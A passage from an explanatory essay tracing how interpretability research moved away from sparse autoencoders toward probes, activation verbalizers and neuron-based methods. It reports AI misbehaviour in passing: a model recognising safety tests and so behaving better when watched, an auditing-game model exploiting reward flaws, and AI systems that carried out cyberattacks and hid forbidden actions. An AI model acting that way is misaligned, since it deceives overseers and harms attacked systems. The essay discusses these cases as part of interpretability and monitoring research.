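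The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. This is reasonable, but the argument's strength depends on how well researchers had chosen the tasks. Sam Marks of Anthropic thought researchers had often picked problems where interpretability had little chance of helping. Nanda conceded that the choice of tasks could have been much better and asked for suggestions.

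The announcement was milder than its reputation. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and it did not rule out returning to them or say that everyone should stop working on them. It admitted that fundamental flaws are hard to tell from fixable ones, and it found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because they had greatly reduced absorption with a fairly small change to training. But it had given up hope that a little more work would make models easy to interpret. It thought that SAEs and their relatives, including transcoders and crosscoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so.

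The team concluded from this that the field was putting somewhat too much effort into SAEs. That effort had made sense when SAEs might have improved everything else in interpretability, which now looked unlikely. The team advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding out what SAEs get wrong. A slightly worse SAE that needed less compute might also be worth having if nobody expected it to find the model's true units.

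One critic on X objected that unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples, is the only way to learn something truly new about a model. They preferred to talk about "interpreter models" because they thought the goal mattered more than the method. Nanda replied that finding the unexpected was still promising, but people had hoped for much more from SAEs, including a complete and crisp decomposition.

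Anthropic drew a different conclusion from much the same evidence and kept using similar tools. Its list of interpretability publications, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, includes two large studies of circuits from March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's announcement. These used cross-layer transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. One forum participant liked the studies partly because Anthropic accepted some manual correction of the results, and so no longer seemed to assume that the method had found a model's true units.

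### "SAE realism" in hindsight

In LessWrong's annual review, where members judge whether older posts have lasted, Smith reassessed his own essay and concluded that he should have been more confident. He thought a better title would have said that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He described the hypothesis, which he also called "SAE realism", as a view that had once been extremely widespread in interpretability, though people rarely spelled it out.

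As evidence, he pointed to how he had written in 2024. He had assumed that readers would recognise the view without much explanation, and he had been polite about it because he expected many of them to hold it. This is better evidence than memory alone, but it only shows what he believed about his audience, and at the time he hadn't been sure that any individual researcher accepted the whole hypothesis. Marks came to a similar view. He had not been counting on an exhaustive decomposition himself, but he said that someone else's comment in the discussion of DeepMind's announcement had made him realise that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs because they hoped for one.

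Smith gave himself some credit for anticipating the field's change of mind but doubted he had caused much of it. He noted that people still found SAEs valuable as an exploratory tool, but he left open whether this value justified the effort of developing them.

### The pragmatic programme

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team was proposing a different way to choose research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, then picking a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a linear probe, and inventing new ones only when those fail. The eight people who signed it include Joshua Engels, who had studied SAE errors and SAE probes, and Bilal Chughtai, who had co-written Apollo's argument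 that activations may not reveal a model's features.

SAEs serve as the cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any activation readable. It measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and the error fell. But nobody knew how much a lower error helped if it was still above zero, or how low it had to be. The team says that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it learned little about whether its original hope was realistic, and that it learned far more once it tested SAEs on tasks they could fail.

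The main positive example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its misbehaviour rate on existing safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless in this case.

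That judgement fits the steering but not the investigation, where the SAE was used to show what had changed inside the model during training. The DeepMind team allows for this difference in its more careful summary, which describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but advises researchers who already have something specific to study that they will do better by building a dataset for it.

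A proxy task can be broad, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. The team warns that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real deception. For research that begins with curiosity, the team suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that can confirm what the researchers think they have found.

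### The defence of ambition

Leo Gao argued for continuing an ambitious programme, and some forum commenters doubted that anyone can plan a breakthrough. The opposition continued in 2026 with the essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether partial understanding has partial value, and less about SAEs themselves. Enumerative safety is of little use until the list of features is complete, so a programme that aims at it could fail practical tests for years while making real progress. Google DeepMind replies that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research without feedback is slower and makes it easy for researchers to fool themselves. It wants people to judge even ambitious work partly by its results on tasks, and acknowledges that this may be controversial.

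The history of SAEs supports the warning about feedback, because developers spent a long time improving a number whose meaning nobody knew. That history gives less support to the idea that researchers should aim lower, since the failure of one method can also be a reason to look for a better theory. A reader of Smith's 2024 essay had similarly worried that the field was trying to "cash in" too early on methods with known flaws while too few people looked for new ones.

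Another forum commenter was reluctant to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because work that ignores strategy can do more harm than good. The commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI itself, at least until commercial motives took over.

The DeepMind team regards full reverse engineering as one bet among several. It doesn't claim that the goal is impossible or that people should stop pursuing it, but thinks that one more researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere. Its doubts go beyond SAEs, partly because networks can compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Modern AI agents also act over many steps, which gives researchers far more computation to explain.

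### Putting activations into words

The most prominent successors to SAEs at Anthropic do not use a dictionary. Activation oracles train on questions whose answers researchers already know, then answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model thinks someone is testing it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by reconstructing activations, as an SAE does, so it does not need such questions.

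Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

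‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the same squared error as in the SAE's loss, but with English text in place of the latents. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained them on summaries that Claude had written of the text before each activation. At that stage the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

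NLAs differ from SAEs mainly in convenience and range. An SAE is limited to its own latents, which someone still has to interpret, whereas an NLA can produce any description that fits into a few hundred words. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's native language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

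Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still use SAEs to check such readings. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model gave 491 as the answer without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The team used SAE latents to trace the computation and found that a latent for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Across many texts, the latents generally supported the NLA's descriptions, though the descriptions were often too specific for an exact comparison.

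SAEs did worse than NLAs in a direct comparison. An AI agent investigated a version of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which exploited supposed flaws in its reward system by, for example, adding chocolate to recipes. The agent had to discover that the model had learned about these flaws. It could do this with the NLA without seeing any of the training data. An SAE did not reliably help under any conditions. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd behaviors.

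The team acknowledges that the comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. Both tools learned from general text that never mentioned the flaws, but the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of them. This is a real practical advantage, because an auditor with access to a model can always make such a copy, but it doesn't show that describing activations in English is a better way to find what they contain.

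NLAs also make false claims. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved and the descriptions became more informative on other tests. As with SAEs, a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. A false detail in fluent English may also be harder to spot than a puzzling latent.

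Later papers have raised similar concerns. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that both activation oracles and NLAs can leave out information or add plausible details that the activation doesn't support, possibly because the language model writing the description defaults to likely text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description inside a fixed prompt, so a learned adjustment has to convert it into the activation researchers want.

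### The return of the neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire challenged SAEs on different grounds. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread some of the best-known examples of tangled neurons, which he had earlier worked on with Chris Olah. If he is right, SAEs were meant to solve a problem that mostly doesn't exist.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the vision neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated things.

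Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that these figures depend on what one counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical follow-up by his colleagues (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

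Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Neurons need no extra training and no labels. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. If these results hold up, SAEs will have a competitor for discovery that doesn't require training a dictionary.

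Researchers still dispute the larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a person can describe each neuron sensibly without knowing how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

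### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Much of the explanation is that AI models have changed. They do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things.

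Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs some product monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Work on SAEs continues. In June 2026, Anthropic published a fellowship project on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. Anthropic's researchers are also developing tools that need no dictionary. In October, they described an improved version of their Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to identify the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

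### Why they changed course

DeepMind's decision in March 2025 is the clearest case of researchers changing course because of findings about SAEs. The team cited what SAEs had failed to do and named the kind of progress that might lead it to return to them. The decision also rested partly on the strength of simpler methods. A linear probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly would have made SAEs less necessary for that task even if they had worked well.

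The December 2025 programme is weaker evidence about SAEs, because much of the argument for it would still apply if SAEs had worked better. The team gives significant weight to AGI arriving within two to five years, and it particularly values work that could be useful in that time. It says that tight feedback would still matter if AGI were twenty years away. Recent models also do things that researchers could not study before, such as recognising when they are being tested. Someone who expects AGI much later could accept every finding about SAEs and still reasonably spend ten years on reverse engineering.

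Anthropic's explanation for its change counts only partly against SAEs. The difficulty of a complete account weakens the ambitious hope for SAEs, since they were the main tool for achieving one. The rest of the explanation would apply however good SAEs were, because a company whose models have attacked real systems needs to investigate those models soon.

Employers' interests are harder to trace, since researchers seldom discuss them in public. A company that sells AI models has an obvious use for monitors and less immediate use for a theory of how networks work. It may also want to hear that its models are easier to understand than people feared. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.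 Cammarata may still be right, but because laboratories have these interests, their enthusiasm for an idea is poor evidence that it is true.

These decisions are also not independent, because the same few people were involved in several of them. Nanda, Smith, Arthur Conmy and several colleagues signed both DeepMind posts. Engels and Subhash Kantamneni ran the large comparison of SAE probes that DeepMind cited in March 2025. Engels then co-signed the pragmatic programme, while Kantamneni and Marks later worked on NLAs at Anthropic.

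The forums also have their own bias. Their members worry about AI risk more than most researchers do, and many expect powerful AI soon, so they favour work with quick results. A post about changing one's mind is also more interesting than one about using the same tool for a year without incident. LessWrong's moderators featured DeepMind's announcement prominently and praised it for reporting negative results and explaining how those results had changed the team's plans.

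*Sparse Coding*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working full-time on SAEs and related methods. The entry lists DeepMind's announcement among its critiques, so the field was still sizeable after its best-known critics had moved on.
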